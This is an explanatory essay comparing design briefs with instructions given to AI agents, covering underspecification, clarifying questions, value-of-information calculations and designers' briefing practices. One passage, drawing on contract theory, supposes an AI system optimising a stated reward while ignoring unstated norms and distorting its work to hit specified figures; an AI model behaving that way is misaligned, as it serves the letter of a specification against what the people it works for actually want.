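# What studies of design briefs show about communicating intent to AI agents

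## What a design brief is, and how it resembles an instruction to an AI agent

A design brief is the document or message in which a client tells a designer what the client wants, for whom and within what limits. Architects, engineers and product designers all work from briefs. Design researchers have studied how much a brief leaves unsaid, how designers find out or guess the rest, and where the handover from client to designer fails. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. A person gives it an instruction, often a short one, and the agent, like a designer, has to look up, guess or ask about whatever the instruction omits. Designers and agents are both executors, meaning that they carry out tasks on another person's behalf.

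### What a brief contains, and who writes it

The University of Southampton's *Understanding the content and language of design briefs*, a set of exercises for students, lists what a brief contains: the design goal, the context in which the product must work, the constraints, and some criteria for recognising a good proposal. A constraint is a limit, usually a number, that every acceptable design has to meet. Criteria are looser and help in choosing between designs that meet the constraints. Some briefs label the two "demands" and "wishes". The sample brief is for a trolley to hold a home computer. The company had already settled a likely price range, the users and the range of equipment, but someone still had to find out how much the equipment weighs, how people sit and reach when they use it, and which materials would be suitable. A brief like this is more detailed than a product idea but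 less detailed than a full specification.

Other checklists are longer. *The Functions of the Design Brief* (Read and Bohemia, 2012) reproduces one that includes the business case, target users, functional requirements, deadlines and performance measures. There is no standard form, and nearly every organisation uses its own mix of items, which the paper gives as one reason why research on briefs has been limited.

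The client does not always write the brief alone, and the people who will do the work often help write it. In Read and Bohemia's account of consultancy work, the client describes its goals, market, budget and deadlines, and the design team responds with a proposal. After winning the commission, the team often writes a further brief that reflects its own knowledge and skills. Inside a large company, the marketing or research department tends to draft the brief with design, engineering and production managers.

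Briefing is the whole exchange through which client and designer settle the brief, including conversation and revision. In *Managing the Brief for Better Design*, a guide for clients and practitioners, Blyth and Worthington (2010) describe it as a way of reaching a deep understanding of what the client needs, and insist that it is more than presenting documents to a design team. Any comparison with AI has to distinguish the document from the exchange. A one-line instruction to an agent corresponds to the document, and no briefing has taken place if the agent asks no questions and the user never corrects it.

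### One brief, and what it leaves open

Koronis, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *How to Best Frame a Design Brief to Maximize Novelty and Usefulness*, gave a very short brief to first-year university students, who had fifteen minutes to sketch three concepts. In paraphrase, the task is to design a device that improves mobility for people who have low incomes and physical disabilities. Five customer needs follow. The device should:

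- let the user get about independently on ground that is difficult, uneven, narrow or sloping;
- be affordable;
- be simple to maintain and repair;
- help the user get on and off it, in support of daily life;
- be easy to store or move when nobody is using it.

Research on agents provides a way to sort what a brief includes and what it omits. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks and identified four kinds of task information. The goal is the result the person wants, including what counts as finished. Constraints are the rules to follow, such as thresholds and limits. Input is the material to work from. Context is the background that whoever does the task needs to avoid misreading the request.

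The goal of the mobility brief is harder to work from than it looks. The designer knows that somebody should end up more mobile, but not whether that means more mobile than with an ordinary wheelchair, with crutches, or with no device at all. A page of sketches, a working prototype and a set of factory drawings would each satisfy the wording. The brief also does not rank the five needs, so somebody has to decide which gives way when they conflict. A device with big wheels and a motor will climb a rough slope, but it will cost more, fail in ways that a village mechanic cannot repair, and take up more of a small room.

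None of the constraints includes a number. "Affordable" might mean a week's income or a year's, and the buyer might be the user, a charity or a health ministry. "Narrow" might describe a doorway, a market aisle or a path between two fields. Easy repair depends on who does the repairing and what spare parts they can get. The brief also provides no input: a professional would have to collect body measurements, find the prices of existing devices and interview potential users.

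The missing context may be the brief's most serious problem. It doesn't specify a country or a client. "Physical disabilities" covers people who cannot move their legs and people whose hands are too weak to push a wheel, and one device is unlikely to suit both. Poor households also need to cross different ground depending on whether they live in a city tower block or on a hillside farm.

Much of this openness is deliberate. Koronis and colleagues wrote the brief so that students could explore a broad range of concepts. Read and Bohemia report a standing disagreement among design writers, some of whom want prescriptive checklists while others think a loose brief gives new ideas their best chance. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out, or leaves unclear, something the executor needs in order to do what the person wants. If the client is content for the designer to choose the wheel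 size, a brief that omits it is not underspecified in that respect. But a brief can also omit something the client has a strong opinion about, and the two omissions can look the same on paper.

### An instruction to a coding agent

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that assembles the text the model works from, gives it tools and runs its steps. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming. According to its documentation, *Best practices*, the agent can read files, run commands and change code while the user watches, redirects it or walks away. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Claude Code*, lists short instructions beside fuller versions that the company prefers. One short instruction is "add a calendar widget" (a widget is a small interactive panel on a web page).

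Those four words give very little information under the four headings. The goal could be a panel that shows today's date, a list of appointments, or a form in which a visitor picks a day. The instruction includes no constraints, no file to start from, and no context about how the project organises its code or why anyone wants a calendar.

In the fuller version, the user tells the agent to study how the existing home page widgets work, especially how they separate code from interfaces, and names one file as a good place to start. The agent should then follow the same pattern to build a calendar that lets the user select a month and page backwards or forwards to choose a year. It may use only the libraries (ready-made code) already in the project. These instructions supply an input, a constraint, a more definite goal and, through the example, the house style. It is still unclear what should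 happen once somebody has chosen a month, whether the job ends when the panel appears or when it passes some test, and whether the agent may alter the other widgets.

The two examples omit nearly opposite things. The mobility brief covers purpose and people but gives the designer nothing to work from. The fuller calendar instruction includes materials and rules but no purpose, so a reader couldn't tell who needs a calendar. That may be a weakness, since *RealSWE* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on realistic requests, recommends stating the motivation above all when asking for a new feature.

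Agents can repair some omissions without help. Anthropic's *Prompt library* advises users to describe the outcome and let the agent find the files. Pu and colleagues use filenames to show the limit of this ability. An agent can list a folder's contents to find an input file the person didn't name, but it cannot work out what name the person had in mind for the output.

Briefing also has a counterpart in work with AI agents. For larger features, Anthropic's documentation suggests that the user start with a minimal request, let the agent interview them and write a specification, and then open a fresh session to do the work. Anthropic wants these specifications to be self-contained, with the files named and the exclusions stated, because the fresh session has the document but none of the conversation. Design writers mostly dislike a similar arrangement in their own field, which Read and Bohemia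 describe as the "over the wall" method, in which each department finishes its part and passes the project to the next.

The four headings are a convenience, and researchers define them differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three, counting inputs as context, and its constraints mainly set which actions the agent may take, which data it may open, and what it must leave intact. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an analysis of 380 requests from software developers, "constraint" includes the requirements for calling a task complete, which Pu and colleagues would count as part of the goal. A finding about "missing constraints" therefore means different things in different studies. *AM-Bench* also separates completion (finishing the task) from compliance (keeping to its constraints), and counts a run as a success only if it achieves both. A run that produces a perfectly working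 calendar but uses a forbidden library is complete but non-compliant.

### Ambiguity, missingness and the reasons behind them

Underspecification takes two forms. In ambiguity, several readings of the instruction are possible; in missingness, the information is absent. Huang and colleagues illustrate both with a task that originally called for a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version is a request for a suitable summary of the file. In the version with the goal missing, the file is there and no deliverable is. (Pu and colleagues keep the word "underspecification" for missing information and treat multiple readings as a separate problem. The broader usage is more practical, because "affordable" and an unnamed country both leave a designer guessing.)

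Leaving words out of an instruction does not always remove information. In one of Pu and colleagues' examples, the full instruction is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a document of salary rates, and to create a payroll spreadsheet. They delete the clause about calculating. The shortened instruction still includes both filenames and a column headed "Total Earnings", so a competent clerk would probably guess that the earnings need to be calculated from those files.

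When a guess isn't good enough, the executor can ask the person who set the task for clarification. How much asking helps depends on why the information was missing.

Sometimes people know what they want but leave it out. *RealSWE* suggests one reason is that users do not recognise the value of the detail. For example, a charity might have a firm price limit for its mobility device but never think to write it down, and one direct question would be enough to find it out.

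Other people know what they want but cannot put it into words. A wheelchair user may know exactly which ramp she cannot get up, but not its gradient. In software, *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes people who cannot read code and so report the symptoms of a fault only vaguely. Neither could supply a technical specification if asked, but the wheelchair user could point to the ramp or pick the right drawing out of five.

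Some people have not yet decided what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of a user who wants a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the first draft wrong, and requests "a unique tone". When the assistant asks which tone, the user does not know. One draft is then too emotional and the next too distant, and the user settles on an emotionally restrained but still personally revealing narrative only after several more exchanges. Kim and colleagues argue that a clarifying question fails here because the user does not have an answer yet.

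An executor who reads only the instruction cannot tell whether its writer lacks the words for a decision or has not made one, and the essay example is a borderline case. Kim and colleagues assume that the person already leans towards some answer, which the right draft helps them recognise. They acknowledge that people may instead form their preferences during the exchange, in which case the assistant has more influence over what they end up wanting.

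### Where designers and agents differ

Design briefs and instructions to AI agents are similar as texts, including in what they leave out. But they are written and read in quite different circumstances, and any of those differences might stop a finding about designers from applying to agents.

The most obvious difference is shared culture. Read and Bohemia note that departments of one company, even in different countries, are familiar with each other and have an "implicit mutual understanding". A thin brief between them may therefore be enough. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells users to picture the model as a brilliant new employee who lacks context on their norms and workflows. But a new employee will have learned the norms by the third month, whereas an agent may start a new session with no memory of the last one. Claude Code makes up for this with a file of house rules that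 the agent reads at the start of every conversation. Agents do know the general culture of a trade, such as how programmers usually lay out a web page, but not the habits of the particular firm.

Payment and reputation also affect whether an executor asks questions. A consultancy has reason to check before starting, because it may lose the next commission if it disappoints its client, but a designer can also keep quiet for fear of looking incompetent. An agent earns no fee and has no career to protect. Its readiness to ask depends on its training, harness and instructions, all of which developers can change.

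An agent's run can also be much shorter than a design project, which commonly takes weeks and which the client expects to start with meetings. Huang and colleagues stopped each agent run after five minutes, a limit for their test and not for agents in general. At that scale, waiting an hour for an answer takes twelve times as long as the job. According to Pu and colleagues, a question breaks a busy supervisor's concentration and holds up the work, and too many questions erode confidence in the agent.

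Mistakes can also be easier to undo with an agent than in construction, at least for some tasks. A mistake in a construction brief can end up in the building itself, and GIRI's *New Design Guide preview* (2022), from a British initiative against building errors, credits a well-prepared brief with fewer design changes and fewer of the errors, extra costs and delays that follow from them. Claude Code saves a copy of the files before each edit, so a user can let the agent try something risky and rewind if it fails. A wrong guess may then be less trouble than a question. But the saved copies do not cover changes that the agent makes through system commands or outside programs, and somebody has to notice the mistake before rewinding. Designers also lose almost nothing when they throw away early sketches, so the difference may depend more on the task and its stage than on who does the work.

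There are several kinds of evidence on whether such differences matter. Theory can explain why no brief is ever complete and when a question is worth asking, but it does not measure how often either problem arises. In interviews and surveys, designers describe how they find out what clients want, though people do not always describe their own practice accurately. Case studies follow a brief through a whole project in detail, but their findings are hard to generalise. In laboratory studies, researchers give different briefs to different groups, often of students with little time and no client. Experiments on agents allow tighter control, because a researcher can delete one fact from an instruction and repeat the task many times. However, the agent's questions often go to a simulated user, an AI model that knows the full intent and replies at once, as few clients do. Other researchers train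 models to ask questions, or rewrite the instructions and compare the results. Records of real use come from people with real intentions, but rarely include a full statement of those intentions against which to judge the work.

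## Theory: why a brief cannot say everything, and when a question is worth asking

A client can always write a longer brief to leave less out. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) compare trying to specify everything to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers improve their map until it is as large as the empire, and useless. A request that specified every object, shadow and texture in a picture might have to contain as much information as the picture's pixels. Hardly anyone needs that much detail, but a short request causes trouble when it leaves out details that matter to the client.

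Length is the most obvious reason no brief is complete, but theories of problem solving, planning, conversation and contracts offer others. They differ on where the missing information is, and therefore on whether asking the client would help.

### Requirements that turn up during the work

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. They include a definite test for any proposed solution, a way to represent every state between the start and the goal, and an accurate model of how the physical world will respond, all usable with a practicable amount of computation. An architect designing a house, Simon's example, starts without these. Nobody has a test that separates good houses from bad ones, and no list of possible materials is ever complete. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, which the architect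 multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Further conversation adds detail but still leaves the goals "quite incompletely specified".

The architect finds the other requirements along the way. When he reaches the heating system, he remembers or looks up the indoor temperature it must maintain, the coldest weather to expect and how fast the walls lose heat. That small problem is well structured, although the whole design is not. The client could not have put the heat loss in the brief, because nobody had chosen the walls yet.

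On this view, much of what a brief omits can be found in handbooks or learned from people who know the trade, and the client never knew it. An executor who can get it from those sources doesn't need to ask the client. Simon limits the claim by noting that an architect who uses a standard plan avoids the difficulty, that well-structured and ill-structured problems differ only by degree, and that a problem's structure depends on how capable the solver is. An AI model that can recall the building codes of many countries therefore starts with a more structured problem than a novice architect does.

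Better recall doesn't reveal whether this family would give up a bedroom for a larger kitchen, and Simon says less about trade-offs of this kind. He quotes a description of British battleship design in which some fourteen departments found that their requirements overlapped and agreed on compromises at round-table conferences. Those departments had the authority to compromise, which an outside designer often has to get from the client.

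In the same year, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, made a stronger claim in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that a planner cannot fully state some problems, which they called "wicked", before thinking of a solution, because the solution determines which facts matter. For example, the planner needs facts about the labour market if low wages cause poverty, but different facts if poor schooling does. To supply all the information in advance, somebody would have to know every possible solution.

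The mobility brief is a small example of this difficulty. It calls for a device, so the designer wants to know about slopes and doorway widths. If a delivery service or a paved path would help more, the designer instead needs to know why people travel and who owns the land. By writing "device", the client has already chosen part of the solution. Design researchers later called this process, in which problem and solution develop together, co-evolution.

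If Rittel and Webber are right, a thorough round of questions at the start can miss what matters, because the client may not know what to mention until they see a proposal. But they were writing about public policy, where the people affected hold conflicting values and every attempt has lasting consequences. Someone who wants a calendar on a web page, and can undo the result, has a much easier problem. Rittel and Webber's division between wicked and "tame" problems is also hard to reconcile with Simon's continuum. It seems safer to treat wickedness as the degree to which the problem statement changes during the work, which varies from brief to brief.

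### Omissions that save effort

People also leave things out because sorting them out together takes less effort. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how conversation partners build common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they hold mutually. They add to it by nodding, answering and repeating things back, and they stop when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the current purpose. A listener needs a telephone number exactly but usually needs only the gist of a story. Partners also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker may start a description and let the other person finish it. In one quoted exchange, the speaker gets as far as "That tree has, uh, uh" and the listener supplies "tentworms".

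This economy depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have, such as whether the two people can see each other and whether a message arrives as its author produces it. A letter has only two: the writer can revise it before sending, and the reader can go back over it. It is much harder for the reader to correct a letter, so writers take more trouble beforehand. A thin brief is therefore reasonable as the opening of a meeting but risky if it is all the designer will ever receive. When a user instructs an AI agent, the exchange is close to a typed conversation while the user watches and replies, but once the user walks away, the agent has only the instruction to go on, like the reader of a letter.

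The weak point in this theory is that people can believe they share an understanding when they don't. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a synthesis of research from nine fields, collects the evidence. Speakers easily mistake listeners' silence for agreement. In one experiment, people following spoken directions often reached for an object they knew the speaker could not see. Clark and Brennan treat a relevant reply as excellent evidence of understanding, but an AI agent can produce a relevant-sounding reply to almost any instruction, including one it has misread. Abbaschian also describes a 2016 experiment in which people tried to clear up misunderstandings less often when they knew a machine had composed the words they were hearing or reading. The experiment used a chatbot of that time, and people may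 treat current models differently.

Lawyers and economists have a similar theory about contracts, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies to AI. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance. Nobody writes one, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to prove in court. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Sometimes the parties could write more but expect to know more later, so they leave a gap and plan to renegotiate. A client does much the same by postponing the choice of material until the designer has built a first model.

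Contracts work despite their gaps because the surrounding society fills them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker hired to carry boxes across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it because law, custom and the fear of losing her job add an unwritten term to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. By analogy, a brief can be short if the executor knows the relevant norms and has some reason to respect them.

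The analogy is loose because the paper is about reward functions, the numerical scores that developers use to train AI systems, rather than instructions in English. Language models have also learned many ordinary norms from text, so an agent today would probably avoid the vase without a reminder. But the paper's harder variations are still hard, because the executor needs local knowledge to tell them apart. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same people.

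A further objection to applying contract theory to AI agents is that it deals mainly with people who have their own interests and might exploit a gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that a machine does not bargain with its designer and would seem to share the designer's goal, but they argue that a conflict of interest arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people actually want. If so, a result from economics gives a reason not to add detail for its own sake. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, and it can do better by paying a flat salary. A brief that gives exact figures for price and weight but only a vague word for comfort could distort a design in the same way, if the designer's fee or the agent's training depends on meeting the figures.

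### What an answer is worth

An executor with an incomplete brief still has to decide whether to interrupt the client. Decision theory provides a rule, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The value of information is the expected result when the executor learns the true intent before choosing what to do, minus the expected result of the best choice without learning it:

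VoI = Σ b(θ) · maxₐ U(θ, a) − maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

Here θ is a possible intent, b(θ) is the probability the executor gives it, a is an action, U is how good the action is for a person with that intent, and the sums run over all possible intents. The two terms differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. In the left-hand term the executor learns the intent before picking the best action, and in the right-hand term it has to pick one action for all the intents. The executor should ask when the difference is greater than the loss from asking.

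Suppose an agent is told to "add a calendar widget". It estimates a 70% chance that the user wants a panel for picking a date and a 30% chance that the user wants a list of appointments. The right widget is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Without asking, the agent should build the date picker, for an expected result of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it learns the intent first, it always builds the right widget and gets 10. A perfect answer is therefore worth 3. The agent should ask if the question's burden on the user is 1 on the same scale, but not if it is 4.

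The stakes can matter more than the odds. Suppose that the widget goes straight onto a clinic's booking page, where the wrong widget would do damage of 50. Building the date picker now has an expected result of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, and building the appointment list has a worse one, −32. An answer raises the result from −8 to 10, so it is worth 18. If the agent can also decline the job, for a result of 0, it would do that rather than accept −8, and the answer is worth only 10. A safe alternative such as declining makes a question less valuable, and so does an undo button, because it reduces the damage from a wrong guess.

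Real clients sometimes misread a question or answer it in a hurry. The table gives the value of an answer that identifies the true reading of the brief 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, with the same accuracy whichever reading is true.

| Situation | Always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong widget is worth 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong widget costs 50, agent must build one | 18 | 12 | 6 |
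| Wrong widget costs 50, agent may decline | 10 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

In the first row, an answer that was right only 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because the agent's own guess is already that good. The values in the bottom row fall steeply because so much damage is at stake that the agent must be more than 83% sure before building is better than declining. If a 90% reliable user says "appointments", the probability of that reading rises from 30% to about 79%, so the agent should still decline and gains nothing by asking.

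The same arithmetic shows why a fixed confidence threshold is a poor rule for deciding when to ask. When the agent is 95% sure of the date picker, a perfect answer is worth 0.5 if the wrong widget is harmless and 3 if the wrong widget is worth −50. If asking subtracts 1, the agent should ask only in the second case, even though its confidence is the same in both. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against the thresholds that many systems use, and says an agent should weigh how ambiguous the request is, how serious a mistake would be, and how much effort a question demands of the user.

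In Dong and colleagues' own method, an AI model does the calculation. The model proposes several questions and, for each one, estimates the likely replies, how each reply would change its beliefs, and how good its best action would then be. It subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's expected benefit, then asks the user the best question if the result is positive. It repeats this until no question has a positive result. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping.

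But the researchers set the value of a correct answer, 10 for a diagnosis and 1 for a guessed animal, and the penalty for asking a question. A user who wants a calendar supplies no such numbers. A more serious weakness is that the probabilities come from the model itself. An agent that is wrongly 99% sure of its interpretation will calculate that asking is nearly worthless, and its calculation will leave out any interpretation it hasn't thought of.

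Which question to ask also depends on the stakes. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the second question is probably better if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. The assistant has to know the purpose before it can rank the questions. A method that looks only one question ahead can undervalue asking "What is this for?", because the answer may not change the picture by itself, even though it would improve every later question.

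The burden of asking is no easier to measure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalizes conversations by length. Messages within a word limit carry no penalty, and beyond it the penalty rises until a message reaches twice the limit. In one version of its test, the user corrects a wrong answer and the conversation continues, so a first attempt can draw out some of the information that a question would. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) deals with several tasks that share one person's attention. A question about one task takes time the person could have spent on another, while the agent may be able to search for the fact itself or do other work until the reply comes. The value of an answer should also depend on when in the job it arrives.

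People appear to weigh similar things when deciding whether to act or ask. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models this choice using expected regret, which is roughly how much a person can expect to lose by acting without knowing the answer. For the best available action, expected regret equals the value of a perfect answer. In the calendar example, it is a 30% chance of losing 10, or an expected loss of 3.

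### When the client has no answer to give

The formula assumes that one of the readings is true and that the client can say which. This assumption holds for only one of the two kinds of misunderstanding in Abbaschian's taxonomy.

In the first kind, the speaker has a settled meaning and expresses it badly. Abbaschian's example is the collision of two airliners in fog at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. The crew of one aircraft radioed that they were now at takeoff, meaning they had begun their takeoff run. The controller took them to mean they were waiting at the takeoff point. Because the crew knew what they meant, the question "Are you moving?" could have drawn a true answer. With so many lives at stake, it would have been worth asking at almost any level of confidence the controller had in his interpretation.

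In the second kind, the speaker starts talking before working out what they mean. Abbaschian calls this "Intent Underspecification", though the gap is in the speaker's mind and not just in the wording. In an invented example, a manager wants an employee to check on a client account, Henderson, by Friday. The employee writes a risk analysis, but the manager says it isn't what was needed and can't say what was. The request then changes to a call to the client, and finally to a short summary for a meeting. According to Abbaschian, no wording of the original request would have worked, because the manager did not yet have a message to put into words.

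In the calendar example, suppose the user has not decided between the two widgets but, after seeing both, would prefer the date picker with a probability of 70%. If the user can predict this no better than the agent can, the reply to "Which do you want?" gives the agent no new information, so the question is worth 0 and still takes time and effort. It may even do harm if the user feels obliged to pick one and the agent treats the choice as firm. Rough sketches of both widgets would be worth up to 3, less the effort of making them, provided the user recognises the right one on sight.

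Abbaschian's evidence that people speak before they know what they mean comes largely from research on speech. Gaps between turns in conversation are typically under a third of a second, but planning even a one-word reply takes at least 0.6 seconds, so speakers have to commit themselves early. The writer of a brief has hours or weeks, so unformed intent in briefs needs another explanation. Rittel and Webber offer a more plausible one, that the client cannot settle some preferences before seeing what is possible.

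A person's failure to answer a direct question also does not reliably show that their intent is unformed. Abbaschian interprets the manager's failure that way, but the wheelchair user who cannot state the gradient of her ramp has a settled intent and would fail too. In both cases the executor learns only that the person could not answer that question. A question about circumstances might have worked better. The manager could not have said what kind of document was needed, but could perhaps have said what was happening on Friday.

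## Interviews and surveys: how designers find out what clients want

Clients who cannot answer one question can often answer another, and experienced designers have learned over the years which questions work. Researchers have studied this skill mostly by interviewing designers. Interviews are a good way to learn what designers do and why, but they cannot show whether a technique leads to better designs, because they do not compare projects that used it with similar projects that did not. Designers may also remember their successes better than their failures, and the researchers seldom asked clients for their own accounts.

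### Filling the gaps in a brief

For *Design Briefs from the Real World*, Visser (2023) interviewed industrial designers on six continents about particular projects, a number of which had started without a brief. Where briefs did exist, they could be too broad or too narrow. The founders of House of Marley, a brand whose products include speakers, did little more than ask the designer Marc Tappeiner what he wanted to do. The eventual brief, for a brand about sustainability, friendliness and happiness, came out of Tappeiner's presentation. Molten, a Japanese maker of sports balls, was much more specific. It wanted a basketball that looked different from all the others but had the eight panels that international rules then required. Visser chose his cases as illustrations and doesn't count how many briefs were of each kind.

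Kikuchi and Ogawa (2026), in *Brief2Design*, asked six graphic designers at their own company, CyberAgent in Japan, what they do when a request gives too little detail. Two mentioned asking the requester questions. Three compared the job with past or similar projects, and three relied on their own experience or outside resources. Six designers are too few to show how common each habit is, but most of these methods do not involve the client. Comparison with past projects is quick and works well if the client wants what earlier clients wanted, but it does not reveal when a client wants something different. An AI model that fills a gap with the most common choice has the same weakness.

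One of the six designers also described sorting a request into requirements the designer must follow, such as the client's regulations, and parts that are open. The sorting can go wrong because clients sometimes offer freedom they do not mean to give. For *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 designers before building an AI tool to question clients. A graphic designer summed up one sort of client as "You have complete creative freedom. But you don't."

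The form of a question affects what the designer can do with the answer. Lee-Robbins, Ridley and Adar interviewed 12 designers who turn data into charts and graphics for *Client-Designer Negotiation in Data Visualization Projects* (2024). According to Paludan and colleagues' summary, the study's advice to designers is to probe vague goals and to ask what mood and tone a client prefers, rather than ask for examples of designs the client likes. An answer about mood leaves the designer more options than a favourite example, which can tie them to one design. But a client who knows what they want and cannot put it into words will find it much easier to give an example. The advice therefore seems best for clients who are articulate or undecided, and it partly serves the designer's own wish for freedom.

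Designers cannot get some information from the client, however they ask. Toshiba let design students at a Bangkok university spend three months travelling around Thailand to see how people used their refrigerators. Visser reports that in later research for a new model, the students found that people used the top of the refrigerator as a shelf. Some people used it to dry fruit, and others kept a picture of a dead relative there as a small shrine. Toshiba's brief had not mentioned the top of the refrigerator.

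### Changing the client's problem

Designers also question whether the client has described the right problem. A frame is a way of seeing a situation that determines what counts as the problem and as a good result, and reframing means changing that frame. For example, a designer who receives a brief for a mobility device tries to reframe the problem by asking whether a paved path would help more.

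In *Briefing and Reframing* (2010), Paton and Dorst studied how designers work with clients on briefs in visual communication, a field that includes graphic and web design. A later journal article, *Briefing and reframing* (2011), draws on interviews with fifteen experienced designers about projects they considered "typical" and "innovative". It describes how designers draw out the client's frame, change it into a more workable and desirable one, and then reflect the new frame back to the client.

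Paton and Dorst distinguish four roles that a designer can have in a project, depending on how much the client has already decided.

| Role | When the designer joins | Share in defining the problem | Share in defining the solution | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | End of planning | None | None | Low |
| Facilitator | Near the end of planning | None | Partial | Low |
| Expert or artist | Midway through planning | Partial | Full | Medium |
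| Collaborator | Beginning of planning | Full | Full | High |

A technician carries out a plan the client has finished. A facilitator works for a client who knows what they need but wants some help getting it. An expert or artist usually works for a client whose idea is only partly formed. A collaborator works out with the client what the project should be.

The roles help explain why the same question can be welcome in one project and annoying in another. Someone who tells an AI agent to "add a calendar widget" has decided on a calendar but not on its details, so the agent is roughly a facilitator and can reasonably ask which kind of calendar. If it asks whether the page needs a calendar, it is acting as a collaborator, and the user may not want a collaborator. A designer can usually tell from the stage of planning which role the client wants, but an agent that has only the instruction often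 can't.

The table is not a ranking of how good the work is. Paton and Dorst looked for designers who seemed strong at reframing, and such designers are likely to prefer projects that let them do it. Their research method sorts people's ways of understanding something into a hierarchy, and they acknowledge the criticism that this gives the highest category more value than the lowest. A technician may be the best choice for a client who has a finished plan and a week to print it.

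The interviews point to three things that help a client accept a new frame. The first is metaphor and analogy, which move the conversation from a particular product to the qualities a good result should have. One designer remarked that physical things are easy to talk about but tone is not, and a comparison gives both people something concrete to discuss. The second is engaging with the client's context, for instance by doing research with the client or running a workshop designed for them. The third is conjecture, in which the designer suggests how things might be and the client reacts. A good example from a different set of interviews, Visser's, is Tappeiner's presentation to the Marley family. He asked what Bob Marley would do if he were still alive, and covered the walls of a room with a visual answer. The family could respond to that even though they had not written a brief.

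The designers in Paton and Dorst's study also used leading questions to loosen a client's attachment to the original problem. Leading questions are a fault in a survey because they push people towards an answer, but these designers pushed clients deliberately. If the client then agrees, an outsider can't easily tell whether the designer uncovered what the client wanted or talked the client into something else. Kim and colleagues' worry about AI assistants that help people form their preferences applies equally to human designers.

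Three things get in the way of reframing. The client may think of design as solving the problem exactly as stated, and designers who met this view generally complied. Somebody may be fixated on an early idea. The client may also resist what Paton and Dorst call the "journey", an exploration whose outcome nobody knows at the start. The people with the power to decide need to be in these early conversations, or they will not adopt the new frame with everyone else.

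Visser's interviews include one brief that a designer managed to change and one that a design team did not. The Italian studio Italdesign prepared several basketballs for Molten with the required eight panels and added one with twelve, which made the ball's spin easier for players to see. Molten liked the twelve-panel ball so much that it petitioned, successfully, to have the rules changed. Italdesign could safely break the eight-panel requirement because it had also supplied balls that met it and left the choice to Molten.

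The Thai students' first research for Toshiba suggested that the refrigerator did not need a handle. The brief included one, earlier models had always had one, and the students could not persuade the marketing team to drop it. Mitsubishi then introduced a refrigerator without a handle and gained significant market share, after which Toshiba asked the university to help it design one too. If the students had asked Toshiba whether it wanted a handle, they would have got a clear answer that the company later reversed. But in both stories the designers turned out to be right. Visser has no matching case of a designer who talked a client out of a good brief, and such designers may be less willing to be interviewed.

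### Why designers limit their questions

In commercial design, a question often burdens one person while its answer benefits another. Park-Lee and Person (2018) give the most detailed account of this problem in *Briefing Beyond Documentation*. They interviewed 19 experienced industrial design consultants in Finland in 2014, then interviewed nine of them again in 2016 and asked them to correct unfinished diagrams of the findings. Seven consultants also shared documents such as offers and checklists.

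Consultants had to brief and sell at the same time. A consultancy cannot estimate its fee without knowing what the client needs, so most of the briefing happens before the client has agreed to pay for anything. The offer then lists the phases of the project and the hours for each, and clients often strike out or change phases. One consultant called briefing "free work [that] never stops", and another said the first project with a new client is usually "really bad business".

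A consultancy that may not win the job has less reason to ask questions before making its offer. Park-Lee and Person mention a 30-day project worth €30,000, or €1,000 a day. Suppose two more days of briefing before the offer would prevent four days of wasted work later. A consultancy that is certain to get the job would spend €2,000 to save €4,000. With a one-in-four chance of getting it, the consultancy would still spend €2,000 but save only €1,000 on average. The extra briefing pays for itself only if the chance of winning is above one half, or if the questions impress the client enough to improve the odds.

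Once the client accepts the offer, the plan is hard to change. One consultant said that the real conversations take place beforehand and the rest is "just implementation". Most clients did not want to revisit the total budget, so the consultants made room for changes by cutting something else, such as the number of images they produced. A question at this stage may reveal four more days of work that nobody will pay for, so the consultancy has a reason not to ask, even if the answer would greatly improve the product. Park-Lee and Person do not report anyone keeping quiet for this reason. The consultants also had a strong reason to be thorough, since a client whose first project goes badly may not hire a designer again for a long time.

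Long relationships reduced the problem because trust made briefing simpler. Consultants often invoiced regular clients monthly or quarterly instead of quoting a price for the whole job. But few commissions led to long relationships.

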